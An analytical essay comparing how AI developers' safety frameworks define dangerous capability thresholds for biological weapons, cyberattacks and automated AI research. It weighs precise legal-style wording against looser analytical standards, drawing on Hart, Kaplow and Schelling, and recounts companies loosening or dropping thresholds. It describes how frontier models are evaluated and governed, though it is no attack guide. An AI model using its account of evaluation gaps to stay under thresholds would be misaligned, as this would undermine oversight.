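# Legal-style and analytical definitions of dangerous AI capability thresholds

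## What a capability threshold is, and two ways to define one

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a company or a law requires some response, usually stronger safeguards and occasionally a halt to development. These thresholds apply to frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models of their day, and many concern weapons and hacking. For example, a developer might decide that once a model can give real help to a novice who wants to make a pathogen, the company must protect the model against theft and block certain requests before giving outsiders access.

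Developers set these levels out in safety frameworks, which are published policies linking capability thresholds to safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023, and more than a dozen companies had frameworks by the middle of 2025, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of these companies use the term "capability threshold", but Google uses "Critical Capability Level". The underlying idea is what Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes as an if-then commitment: if a model exceeds a certain level of capability, the company brings in a stricter set of safeguards.

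The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares capability thresholds with two alternatives. A company could set a limit on risk itself, as aviation regulators do when they fix an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. But aviation regulators have long records of how aircraft fail, and nobody has such records for frontier AI. A company could instead set a limit on training compute, the amount of computation used to build the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Compute is easy to measure but only loosely connected to danger. The Forum presents capability thresholds as a compromise between the two. That is unsurprising, since its members had already adopted them, but the reasoning holds up. A model's ability to explain how to synthesise a lethal virus is closer to the harm than a count of operations, and easier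 to test than the probability that somebody will use that ability to cause harm.

### From threat to safeguard

The whole chain is easiest to follow in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), with biology as the example. It begins with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, by what route, and what an AI model would add. OpenAI considers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. At the lower of its two biological levels, "High", the threat is that terrorists would attack more often, using known agents. So a model reaches this threshold if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. The usual word for this extra help is uplift.

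No company can test that sentence directly, because doing so would mean watching novices make a pathogen. OpenAI therefore uses measurable proxies for the danger. Its evaluations test whether a model can supply sensitive information at each of five stages of making a biological weapon, from ideation to release. OpenAI sets a cut-off score for the automated evaluations beforehand. If it wants more evidence, it can commission slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

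The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders. The committee makes a recommendation, which the company's top leadership accepts or rejects. If a model is rated High, the framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards in place before releasing it. "Critical", the level above, covers abilities that open up a new kind of threat, and requires safeguards during development as well. Someone must then judge whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. The Frontier Model Forum treats this judgement as a separate threshold, so a model can cross a capability threshold and still be released.

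### What the definition is for

People who write down the ability in the middle of this chain may want quite different things from the words.

A legal-style definition fixes its terms in advance so that an outsider can decide whether a model meets it, and consequences follow from that decision. The British government stated this aim in guidance that Pistillo (2025) quotes in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*: thresholds should rest on "specific, testable observations", so that several observers with the same information would agree whether a model had met one. An analytical definition helps people understand, assess or forecast a danger. They apply it by judgement and expect to change it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the Preparedness Framework this sort of purpose, describing it as a guide for spotting progress in capability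 and planning the company's response.

The two kinds of definition differ in how freely a developer should be able to revise them. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would change its framework to better reflect future models. Such changes are routine for an analytical definition, and a company that refused to make them would be relying on an outdated understanding of the danger. But a legal-style definition would be of little use to an outsider if the developer could rewrite it a week before a ruling on whether the threshold had been crossed.

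Both companies now keep a definition of each kind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and the company notes in a footnote that it addresses statutory definitions, such as those in California's frontier AI law SB 53, in separate compliance documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices line up with California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI notes there that its separate Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

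Legal theory has a similar, older distinction between rules and standards. A rule, such as a 55 mph speed limit, sets its content before the event, while a standard, such as a duty to drive with care, leaves the content to the judge. A rule is easy to apply but gives the wrong result in some cases. It is over-inclusive when it penalises a harmless case, such as a driver doing 60 on a dry, empty road, and under-inclusive when it permits a harmful one, such as a driver doing 50 in thick fog. A judge applying the standard can decide both cases correctly, but the drivers cannot be certain beforehand what the judge will decide, and another judge might disagree.

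The distinction between rules and standards in law does not map neatly onto the one between legal-style and analytical definitions, because a legal standard such as "drive with care" is as vague as any analytical definition. Writers on safety frameworks also don't always divide the subject this way. Pistillo, for example, sorts researchers' complaints about the frameworks by whether the critics wanted more specific policies, broader ones, or ones that outsiders could verify.

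### Precision, consequence and who decides

How precisely a threshold is worded is separate from whether it is binding, meaning that a consequence follows automatically, though arguments about AI thresholds often treat the two as the same property. A law against careless driving is vague, for example, but a driver who breaks it still pays a fine. Neither property determines who decides whether a case falls inside the definition.

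OpenAI sets exact cut-off scores in advance, but it calls them "indicative" and they are not binding. A model's scores go into a report, and the finding also reflects what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including evidence about the quality of the test. The Safety Advisory Group can respond to a report by asking for more research. A model could therefore score above the cut-off without OpenAI ever declaring that it has reached the threshold. This is reasonable in part because a flawed test should not halt a company.

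The contrast is sharper inside Anthropic's 2026 policy, where the most numerical threshold has one of the softer consequences. The threshold for automated research can be met in two ways: AI systems could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or the rate of AI progress could double. Anthropic explains doubling with an example: if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by about 81. The threshold for known chemical and biological weapons contains no number and depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people. Yet Anthropic makes the firmer promise for the weapons threshold. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, lists what the company commits to regardless of its competitors: at the weapons threshold it will keep at least its existing protections,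 while at the research threshold it will pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic says are "not hard commitments".

A vague phrase can constrain a developer quite tightly if doubt counts against the developer. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company had to show that a model was sufficiently far below the relevant thresholds. If it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed them and upgrade its safeguards. The policy therefore did not require agreement on exactly where "significantly help" begins. OpenAI made a comparable finding in August 2026, when it reported that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in an unreleased model.

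Under both frameworks, the developer itself applies the threshold definitions. Observers could reasonably differ over the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" in OpenAI's first framework, according to a complaint Pistillo reports, and this seems right. How much that matters depends on whose opinion counts. If only OpenAI's does, an outsider's disagreement changes nothing, and more precise wording would mainly help the outsider argue publicly that the company was wrong. If a regulator can overrule the company, the vague phrase gives the regulator considerable power. Anthropic concedes that parties may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and recommends that third parties eventually judge whether a developer's arguments are adequate.

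A policy can also define a threshold precisely but leave the required response vague. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* credits OpenAI with thinking more clearly in the 2025 version about how tests and safeguards fit together, but concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards generally do not state how sure the company must be that the safeguards work. OpenAI also allows itself to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, but only if it announces the change, judges that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stays more protective than the other developer.

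### Three definitions read closely

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is a good example because it is among the most carefully worded in the field. A model can meet it by satisfying either of two conditions. It satisfies what could be called the exploit condition if it can find and develop, "without human intervention", "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It satisfies the strategy condition if, starting from nothing more specific than "a high level desired goal", it can "devise and execute" a complete attack on a hardened target using a "novel" strategy.

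Some of these terms an outsider could check. Others still need somebody's judgement:

- "Functional" and "zero-day" are the easy ones. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, and a functional exploit works when somebody runs it.
- "Of all severity levels" has two readings. Perhaps the model must produce exploits at every grade of severity, or perhaps it is enough that its reach extends up to the worst grade.
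- "Many" has no number. An assessor who had watched a model break into six systems could argue it either way.
- "Hardened" describes systems whose owners have set them up to resist attack, and most serious owners have done some of that. OpenAI uses "reasonably hardened" in its High threshold, so it evidently has a scale in mind, but the definitions do not mark the steps.
- "Critical systems" plainly includes the controls of a power grid. Whether it includes a web browser, which billions of people depend on in a different way, is arguable.
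- "Without human intervention" leaves open what counts as intervening. Somebody has to choose the target and start the run, and somebody may restart it when it stalls.
- "Novel", in the strategy condition, raises the question of novel to whom, and how different from known attacks a strategy has to be.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), in which the company first found that a model had met the threshold, repeats the formal conditions and also paraphrases them for general readers. The paraphrase describes the condition on human intervention slightly more loosely, saying that the model works "without a person guiding each step". A long operation in which a person stepped in twice would fit that description but would not clearly meet the original condition. The looser wording probably reflects no change of policy, but an outsider judging a close case would want to know which version applies.

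This definition is also both over- and under-inclusive. The exploit condition covers a model that would be very useful to a hospital's security team, which has to find unknown flaws before it can fix them. Taken alone, the condition would also miss a model that could break into only one kind of system, even if that system ran the water supply of several countries. The strategy condition may cover this second model, which is presumably part of the reason for having two conditions. If a model meets the definition, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which it had not done when it published the framework. This is one of the most drastic consequences in the document, and it depends on a definition with about seven debatable terms.

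Anthropic's weapons threshold of 2025 is shorter and looser. It covers the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" create or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as an example. The threshold depends mostly on the word "significantly", but the definition does not say what the help should be compared with. The Frontier Model Forum reports that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline in its initial assessments, whereas OpenAI writes its baseline year, 2021, into the definition. The two companies also differ slightly on who counts as a novice. OpenAI requires a basic *relevant* background, while Anthropic omits "relevant", so a computer science graduate with no laboratory experience seems to count for Anthropic and may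 not for OpenAI. Read strictly, the "and" before "deploy" could exclude a model that helps someone make a weapon but not deploy it.

Anthropic kept most of this wording in the July 2026 version, but confined it to chemical and biological weapons and added that they must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The addition narrows the definition but gives assessors another phrase to disagree about. In 2025, a model that crossed the threshold required the ASL-3 Standard, a package of protections against misuse and against theft of the model by non-state attackers. A biosecurity expert would have little difficulty saying what the definition covers or recognising a flagrant case, though two experts might well disagree about a marginal one.

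Now suppose that a statute covered every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (the European Union's AI Act contains a threshold of this kind). An auditor with access to the training logs could apply it without running the model, and little would need interpreting except which computations count as training. But the threshold isn't defined in terms of weapons or hacking. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a compute threshold may exclude smaller models with harmful abilities and may also burden evaluators with many large models that have only benign ones. It would use such a threshold at most as a first filter for deciding which models to examine.

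## The case for precise definitions written like law

People who favour legal-style definitions want capability thresholds that describe the danger but are about as easy to apply as a compute threshold. Their main reason is that they distrust AI companies. If a company leaves itself room for judgement, they expect it to interpret the threshold in its own favour when it has a valuable model ready for release, and they doubt that a regulator or a rival could hold it to a phrase like "significantly help".

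### Lines that move

Suppose a company promises stronger safeguards once a model can significantly help novices make a weapon, and then builds one that helps them somewhat. The company can decide that the help isn't significant and leave the safeguards as they are, without changing its written policy. Nobody outside would know that the threshold had changed. If the company had promised to add the safeguards when a model doubled the share of novices who completed a particular laboratory task, it would have to add them or publish a new number.

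In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object for this reason to words such as "meaningful", "material" and "reasonably" in developers' cyber thresholds. They warn that as models improve, such "malleable definitions could lead to ever-shifting thresholds".

Developers have changed or removed thresholds, including some precise ones. Google DeepMind once had a threshold for models that could substantially accelerate AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The September 2025 version keeps "substantially" but replaces the doubling with a comparison to "historical rates". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) records this change and a starker one at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025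 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests, and in August it published a final framework without them. OpenAI's first framework would have rated a model high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later removed that figure, and Jackson and colleagues call the reason unknown.

So numerical thresholds did not keep any of these three companies from changing its position, but they did leave evidence of the change. Anyone can compare the two versions of Google DeepMind's text, whereas a company that quietly reinterprets "significantly" leaves nothing to compare. This is an advantage, though a smaller one than having a threshold that doesn't change. Outsiders also can't learn from the comparison why the company made the change. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company may have learned that its first threshold was badly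 set, and they complain mainly that Google DeepMind and xAI gave no clear reasons. Anthropic did explain its reasons at length when it rewrote its policy in 2026.

It is less certain how common such retreats are. *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, a September 2026 opinion piece in The Business Times, includes the claim that nine of the twelve leading AI companies set thresholds and then loosened them under competitive pressure. Stelling and colleagues documented weakened wording at only two companies, the two that revised their frameworks during the scoring.

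### Liability before the catastrophe

Some campaigners want an international ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), a lawyer who posts as Katalina objects to proposals that define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction. She argues that nobody could enforce such a rule, because it would apply only after the extinction had happened. She says the law should instead forbid precursors, meaning the abilities that would make the catastrophe possible.

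Katalina's point about timing goes too far, because a ban on systems that *could* cause extinction can apply before any harm occurs, much as police can stop a dangerous driver who hasn't hit anyone. But a regulator would have to persuade a court that a particular model could end humanity, the developer would deny it, and no accepted test would settle the matter. Her conclusion therefore still holds, but because of the difficulty of proof rather than timing. It also applies to fewer proposals than she first suggested. When a reader replied that most proposals already rely on limits on training compute or hardware, she agreed that her claim had probably been too broad.

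For the precursors she wants strict liability, under which a developer would be liable for building a forbidden system even if it meant no harm and took every care. She offers three precedents:

- European data protection law lets regulators fine a company for inadequate security whether or not anyone has deliberately broken in.
- European product law makes a manufacturer liable for a defective product however careful it was.
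- American export-control law makes it an offence to supply restricted software without a licence, whatever the supplier intended.

These precedents support precise wording less than she suggests. "Inadequate" and "defective" are vague standards, and a product claim usually can't succeed until somebody has suffered damage. Of the three, only export control relies on anything like a fixed list. A legislature could impose liability early and still write the definition loosely.

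Katalina answers that vague definitions are tolerable in ordinary law. If a court confuses murder with manslaughter, the result is tragic but society survives, and the prospect of prison discourages people from testing the boundary. She expects an AGI ban to resemble the EU's AI Act, which forbids companies to sell or use certain systems, such as those for social scoring. She points out that the Act doesn't stop a company from building such a system internally, and that it relies mainly on fines imposed after a violation. She thinks companies that risked only money would study the definition and build right up to its edge.

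Katalina compares this to corporate tax. Multinational companies stop just short of illegal evasion and can prove with audited accounts that they have broken no law. They get away with "maybe 80%" of what the law was meant to prevent, and she writes that "we cannot afford an AGI ban" that companies avoid to the same degree.

The 80% is an illustration, not a measurement, but a bigger problem is that the example supports the other side about as well as hers. Tax codes are among the most precise laws. They specify rates, dates and ownership percentages, so advisers know exactly where each line falls and can plan around it. A company with a vague duty to pay its fair share would find planning much harder, though it could reasonably complain about arbitrary treatment. Many countries have added broad anti-avoidance rules, which let a court disregard a scheme that has no real purpose except to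 save tax.

Katalina could reply that tax law is precise about the wrong things. A company can move its profits abroad on paper while carrying on the same business, but a developer can't use paperwork to remove a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers. A threshold tied to that ability should be harder to dodge. This seems partly right, but somebody still has to measure the ability, and a developer could test half-heartedly or split a dangerous task between two models that each stay below the threshold. Katalina also wants penalties too heavy for a company to treat as a running cost, but those would discourage evasion under a vague rule as well.

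She sees a better model in nuclear weapons. Governments drew lines at tests of zero yield, 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kg over 300 km, she writes, rather than banning "whatever weapons might end humanity". Inspectors could check these limits, and conventional weapons stayed legal. She thinks an AGI ban needs to be just as selective, because states are unlikely to agree to halt all frontier development.

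The figures are real, but not all of them mark bans. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the two weights to plan inspections, and the missile figures come from an export-control arrangement that isn't a treaty. Her AI equivalents, which she offers only as illustrations, are also much less exact. They are autonomous replication, scalable resource acquisition and systematic deception, and an assessor would find "scalable" and "systematic" no easier to apply than "significant". This imprecision matters by her own account, because she expects policymakers to fall back on compute limits if nobody offers them a better definition, and she expects companies to find ways around those limits.

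A precise list can also fail to serve its purpose. Another reader of the post brought up the American assault weapons ban, which covered named models, particular features and magazines of more than ten rounds. Some hunting rifles that stayed legal were more powerful than the banned guns, and this reader thought much of the list only described how a weapon looked. Katalina thought the definitions had at least made the ban workable as law, and both of them may be right.

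### Something for outsiders to check

Stelling and colleagues, working at the research organisation SaferAI, tried to find out what outsiders can learn from the frameworks as they stand. They scored twelve developers on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs itself. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0%, if it didn't mention the matter, to 100%. Firm commitments earned more than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored governance and another scored the rest, then two more reviewed everything for consistency.

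The median developer scored 18% overall. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%. Two of the criteria cover the thresholds themselves, one for definitions in words and one for definitions in numbers.

| Developer | Overall score | Thresholds defined in words | Thresholds defined in numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 50% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | 25% |
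| G42 | 24% | 25% | 10% |
| Meta | 21% | 50% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 25% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 25% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 10% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 25% | 25% |
| Naver | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 10% | 0% |

No company earned more than 25% for numerical thresholds, and eight earned 10% or less, even though a company could get credit for naming a measurable test without setting a cut-off. OpenAI earned some of its credit with a threshold for AI self-improvement: a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No company scored above 10% for numerical targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a promise that fewer than 1% of attempts to trick a model past its restrictions will succeed.

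These scores measure what the companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was any good, so a company could score well with a threshold set far too high to catch anything. The criteria also reward the researchers' own view of risk management. They come from an earlier proposal, based on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, that three of the researchers helped to write. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, to write the framework that came third. The scorers also had to distinguish "partially addressed" (25%) from "moderately addressed" (50%), a judgement much like the ones they criticise. To their credit, they published their reasons for all 780 scores, so a sceptic can dispute any of them.

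Stelling and colleagues accept that loose wording may suit a company that is still learning how to manage these risks, but they worry that lawmakers have begun to treat the frameworks as enforceable. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. If a company can be fined only for breaking promises it wrote itself, its lawyers have good reason to keep those promises vague.

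*Responsible Scaling*, a critique of Anthropic's original policy by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends that a government agency or an industry body, rather than the developer, standardise the thresholds. IAPS wanted limits on absolute risk, because a relative limit treats doubling a one-in-a-billion risk the same as doubling a one-in-a-thousand risk, which does far more harm. From other industries, it took a maximum tolerance of between one in 10,000 and one in 10 billion per year for events that kill at least 1,000 people.

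That range spans a factor of a million, and nobody has a reliable way to tell where in it a given model falls. A developer and its critics could make honest estimates that fall on opposite sides of any limit within it, so a numerical limit helps outsiders only if they can measure what it limits.

### Whose ability, and compared with what

A definition can also leave out something an assessor needs, which is harder to spot than a vague adjective. Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, compared developers' cyber thresholds and found that the thresholds often leave unclear whose ability is being assessed. For example, a threshold for automating attacks on hardened targets may not specify whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert. An expert might succeed with a model that would leave a novice stuck, so two careful assessors could reach opposite findings.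 A developer that tests without expert attackers may also underestimate the danger.

Some companies specify the attacker. Amazon's threshold refers to a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's 2025 wording covered the ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated attacks but didn't specify who would be using the model. This omission matters less when the definition requires the model to work alone, as one condition of OpenAI's Critical threshold does, because the user's skill is then hardly relevant.

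The baseline is often missing as well. Google's cyber threshold requires "sufficient uplift" without a clear statement of what the attacker would have had otherwise. Many developers compare a new model with AI that is already available, and Jackson and colleagues think this lets dangerous levels of ability come to seem normal. For example, if each new model lets attackers work 20% faster than the last, no single release looks alarming, but after five releases they work about two and a half times as fast.

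A fixed baseline, like the 2021 one in OpenAI's biological threshold, prevents this drift, but eventually almost every model will exceed it. That includes models that add nothing to what anyone can download for free, and withholding such a model would protect nobody. Neither a fixed nor a moving baseline is obviously right, but a definition that doesn't specify which to use leaves the choice to whoever runs the test.

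Magic, a small developer, comes closest to supplying these missing details. Its threshold covers a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. It also covers the case where a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure, though the word "substantial" is still open to interpretation.

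Although Jackson and colleagues advocate hard lines, they also criticise developers for treating thresholds as yes-or-no cut-offs when the evidence usually supports only a range of likelihoods. They prefer Bayesian networks, which link the steps of an attack and update the probability of each as evidence arrives. These would represent the risk more faithfully than a cut-off, but where data are scarce the probabilities would come from experts' estimates. A court would also still need someone to decide which probability is too high.

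### Lines that rivals can see

A company might stop at a threshold if it expected its competitors to stop there too. The economist Thomas Schelling explained how adversaries who don't trust each other can settle on a shared limit. Each side prefers some limit to none, but wants one slightly more in its own favour. They can therefore keep haggling over any compromise unless both recognise one point as the obvious place to stop.

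Simple points are the easiest to agree on. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, an essay on Schelling's book of that name, gives the example of a bargainer who demands 52.3% and has to explain why it shouldn't be 51% or 55%, whereas nobody has to justify an even split. Schelling noticed that long negotiations over complicated formulas often end at equal shares, or at the shares the parties agreed on in some earlier, irrelevant negotiation.

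In a passage from *Arms and Influence* reproduced in *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling considers limits on poison gas that the armies of the Second World War might have adopted, such as allowing it only for defending forces or only against soldiers. Some of these limits might have made sense, but "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and in what circumstances, while "no gas" is "simple and unambiguous". The armies kept to the limit of no gas.

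Schelling saw the same thing in nuclear weapons. In *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), he recalled that the novelist C. P. Snow had in 1960 called nuclear war within a decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the powers disarmed drastically. Yet Israel did not use nuclear weapons against the Egyptian armies that crossed the Suez Canal in 1973, and Britain did not use them in the Falklands. By the end of the 1950s, engineers could make a nuclear weapon less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. Governments kept treating all nuclear weapons as a separate class, though some military planners thought the small ones should be exempt. Schelling acknowledged that luck might partly explain sixty years without nuclear war.

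This supports simple lines more than it supports precise ones. The line against nuclear weapons was a poor guide to destructive power, since it ruled out a small nuclear weapon and permitted a larger conventional one, but everybody knew where it was. A threshold with several qualified conditions is more like a rule that permits "some gas". The compute figure in the European Union's AI Act is crude, but it may do better because lawmakers have already adopted it and other governments can copy it without reopening the argument.

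The European participants in the war had all signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed gas, but Schelling thought this only gave them an agreement they could keep if they chose. The threat that the other side would use gas in return enforced it. OpenAI's option to relax its safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones is similarly reciprocal. The Frontier Model Forum has defended this kind of flexibility by arguing that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. But retaliating with gas hurts the army that used it first, whereas a company that relaxes its safeguards mostly endangers the public.

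Adversaries can also get past a limit gradually, in steps too small to provoke a response. Athenarium's discussion of Schelling's ideas describes these salami tactics and recalls his example of the Berlin Wall. The West had committed itself to Berlin, but it wasn't clear that this obliged it to oppose a wall by force, and the Soviets probably guessed that the West wouldn't. A developer could similarly approach a capability threshold through a series of upgrades that each look too minor to justify retesting.

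The analogy with gas warfare is weakest on visibility. An army knows when somebody has attacked it with gas, but a company can't see the test results of a rival's unreleased model. Even with a clear threshold, it has to trust the rival's account of those results unless an inspector can check them.

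## The case for looser analytical definitions

An inspector with full access to a rival's unreleased model would still have to decide whether it had worked "without human intervention" or given a novice "significant" help. People who favour analytical definitions think no drafter can remove the need for such judgments. They argue that a fixed definition describes the dangers its writers had in mind, and that AI models change faster than the definition does.

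### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic version of this argument in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that forbids vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but the word "vehicle" doesn't settle whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. General words have a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones, a feature Hart called "open texture". An official who rules on a doubtful case is making a choice, even if the official claims only to be following the rule.

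Hart traced the doubt to two limits on lawmakers. They can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. The people who wrote the park rule wanted quiet, but they hadn't decided how much quiet to give up so that a child could drive a toy car. They could add toy cars to the definition, but people would later invent other things it didn't address.

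Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had both limits. It defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, pointed out that several models might cause a catastrophe together even if each stayed below the threshold on its own. Anthropic (2026) later recalled that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote the policy. They can now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks by themselves.

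The trouble over aims came from Anthropic's threshold for models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help. Any model that reached it would automatically have required stronger safeguards. A year later Anthropic decided that these abilities, at the level it had first described, didn't call for those safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more testing. It explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were.

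Hart still thought rules were useful, because most cases fall in the core of what their general words mean. Someone who wants legal-style definitions can agree with him and accept a few doubtful cases, like the toy car in the park. But an assessor of frontier models may see mostly doubtful cases, because developers improve their models in steps. A model that is plainly over the threshold usually follows one that was close to it, and the company most needs a ruling on the close one.

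Kasirzadeh borrows the terms "reliable" and "valid" from social science. A measurement is reliable if different assessors get the same result, and valid if the result reflects what they wanted to measure. Legal-style definitions aim at reliability. Fixed wording misleads when it is reliable but not valid, because assessors can then all agree that a dangerous model is below the threshold.

She also doubts that precise figures are always as principled as they look. Anthropic had defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and she found no clear justification for choosing those figures over others. A company could lobby for a higher death-toll threshold to escape stricter rules. But she doesn't side with those who favor looser definitions. She warned that Anthropic's undefined upper safety levels could become a "moving target", and she wanted their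 thresholds set much more conservatively.

### When a rule is worth its price

Louis Kaplow, an economist and lawyer, compared the costs of rules and standards in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule costs more to write because somebody has to investigate the problem in advance, but a standard costs more to apply because each judge, and each person who wants to obey the law, has to investigate it again. Rules therefore cost less overall where similar cases come up often.

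Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator can write a detailed rule about dangerous models for $2 million and then apply it for $50,000 per model. A standard such as "no unreasonable risk" costs $200,000 to write and $350,000 per model to apply. The rule is cheaper for *n* models when

2,000,000 + 50,000*n* < 200,000 + 350,000*n*,

which is true when *n* is greater than 6.

| Models judged before the wording goes out of date | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
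|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.1 million | $0.9 million |
| 6 | $2.3 million | $2.3 million |
| 20 | $3.0 million | $7.2 million |

Precise rules work well for speed limits because police apply the same number to millions of similar cars. Only a few companies build frontier models, they release a handful each year, and a new model may differ from the last in the way that matters for the definition. If a precise definition goes out of date after two models, the regulator has spent more than twice what a looser standard would have cost, and must then pay to write a new one.

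This is a good argument, but it depends on what counts as a case. Kaplow included everyone who has to work out what the law requires, not just the judge. Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to rerun its full set of tests after a fourfold increase in a model's effective compute (a measure that combines computation with better algorithms) or after six months of smaller improvements. If a dozen developers each did this, they could exceed six cases well within a year. A standard also becomes easier to apply as judges publish decisions for others to follow, but one developer's finding about its own model doesn't bind another developer.

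The sums above also leave out losses from mistakes, which could be far larger than any amount in the table. Rules lead to mistakes when they fit a new case badly, and standards do when an assessor is biased, rushed or short of evidence. We can't tell from Kaplow's argument which kind of mistake will do more harm here. But the argument suggests fixing in advance the things that change little from one model to the next, such as how long a company must keep its test records, and leaving open those that change a lot, such as the signs of dangerous biological skill.

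### Knowing the line before training

Developers can object, with good reason, that if a regulator decides only afterwards what the standard required, a company learns too late whether it should have trained the model. By then it has spent months and a great deal of money on training, and protections against theft also take time to build. The uncertainty might lead cautious companies to give up harmless projects and reckless ones to go ahead in the hope of a lenient ruling.

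However, knowing where a threshold lies is less useful if a developer can't predict whether its next model will cross it. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer: its tests should give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale short of danger. After a year, Anthropic admitted that it hadn't explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, because its techniques couldn't give confident predictions. The next version of the policy asked only for informal estimates. Of the measures usually proposed for thresholds, training compute is the only one a developer can know fairly exactly beforehand, and it is a crude proxy.

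The reply is more convincing about safeguards. A company has to know which attackers it must keep out long before there is a model to steal. Anthropic's 2025 security standard was precise enough for a security team to plan around. It covered criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies, left out state programmes that specifically targeted the company, and was expected to occupy roughly 5–10% of employees. For the most advanced abilities, the 2026 policy instead points to security "roughly in line with" the fourth of five levels on a scale by RAND, a research institute, and leaves the specific measures open.

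A regulator could also give developers notice without writing a detailed rule, by telling them in advance how it would treat a planned training run. Tax authorities in many countries do this for companies' planned transactions. However, the regulator would have to rely on the same uncertain forecasts as the developer.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic had begun to loosen its policy well before 2026. In October 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required itself to argue that each model was far enough below the thresholds. Anthropic reasoned that fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. It also disclosed some small breaches of the old policy. For example, it finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline because its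 teams were improving their methods. It then extended the interval to six months. Rules that fit poorly should come to light through disclosures like this, but Anthropic itself judged that its breaches had posed little risk.

By early 2026 the looser approach had problems too. One of Anthropic's thresholds covered models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't meet this threshold, but conceded that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, a complete rewrite that dropped the entry-level threshold.

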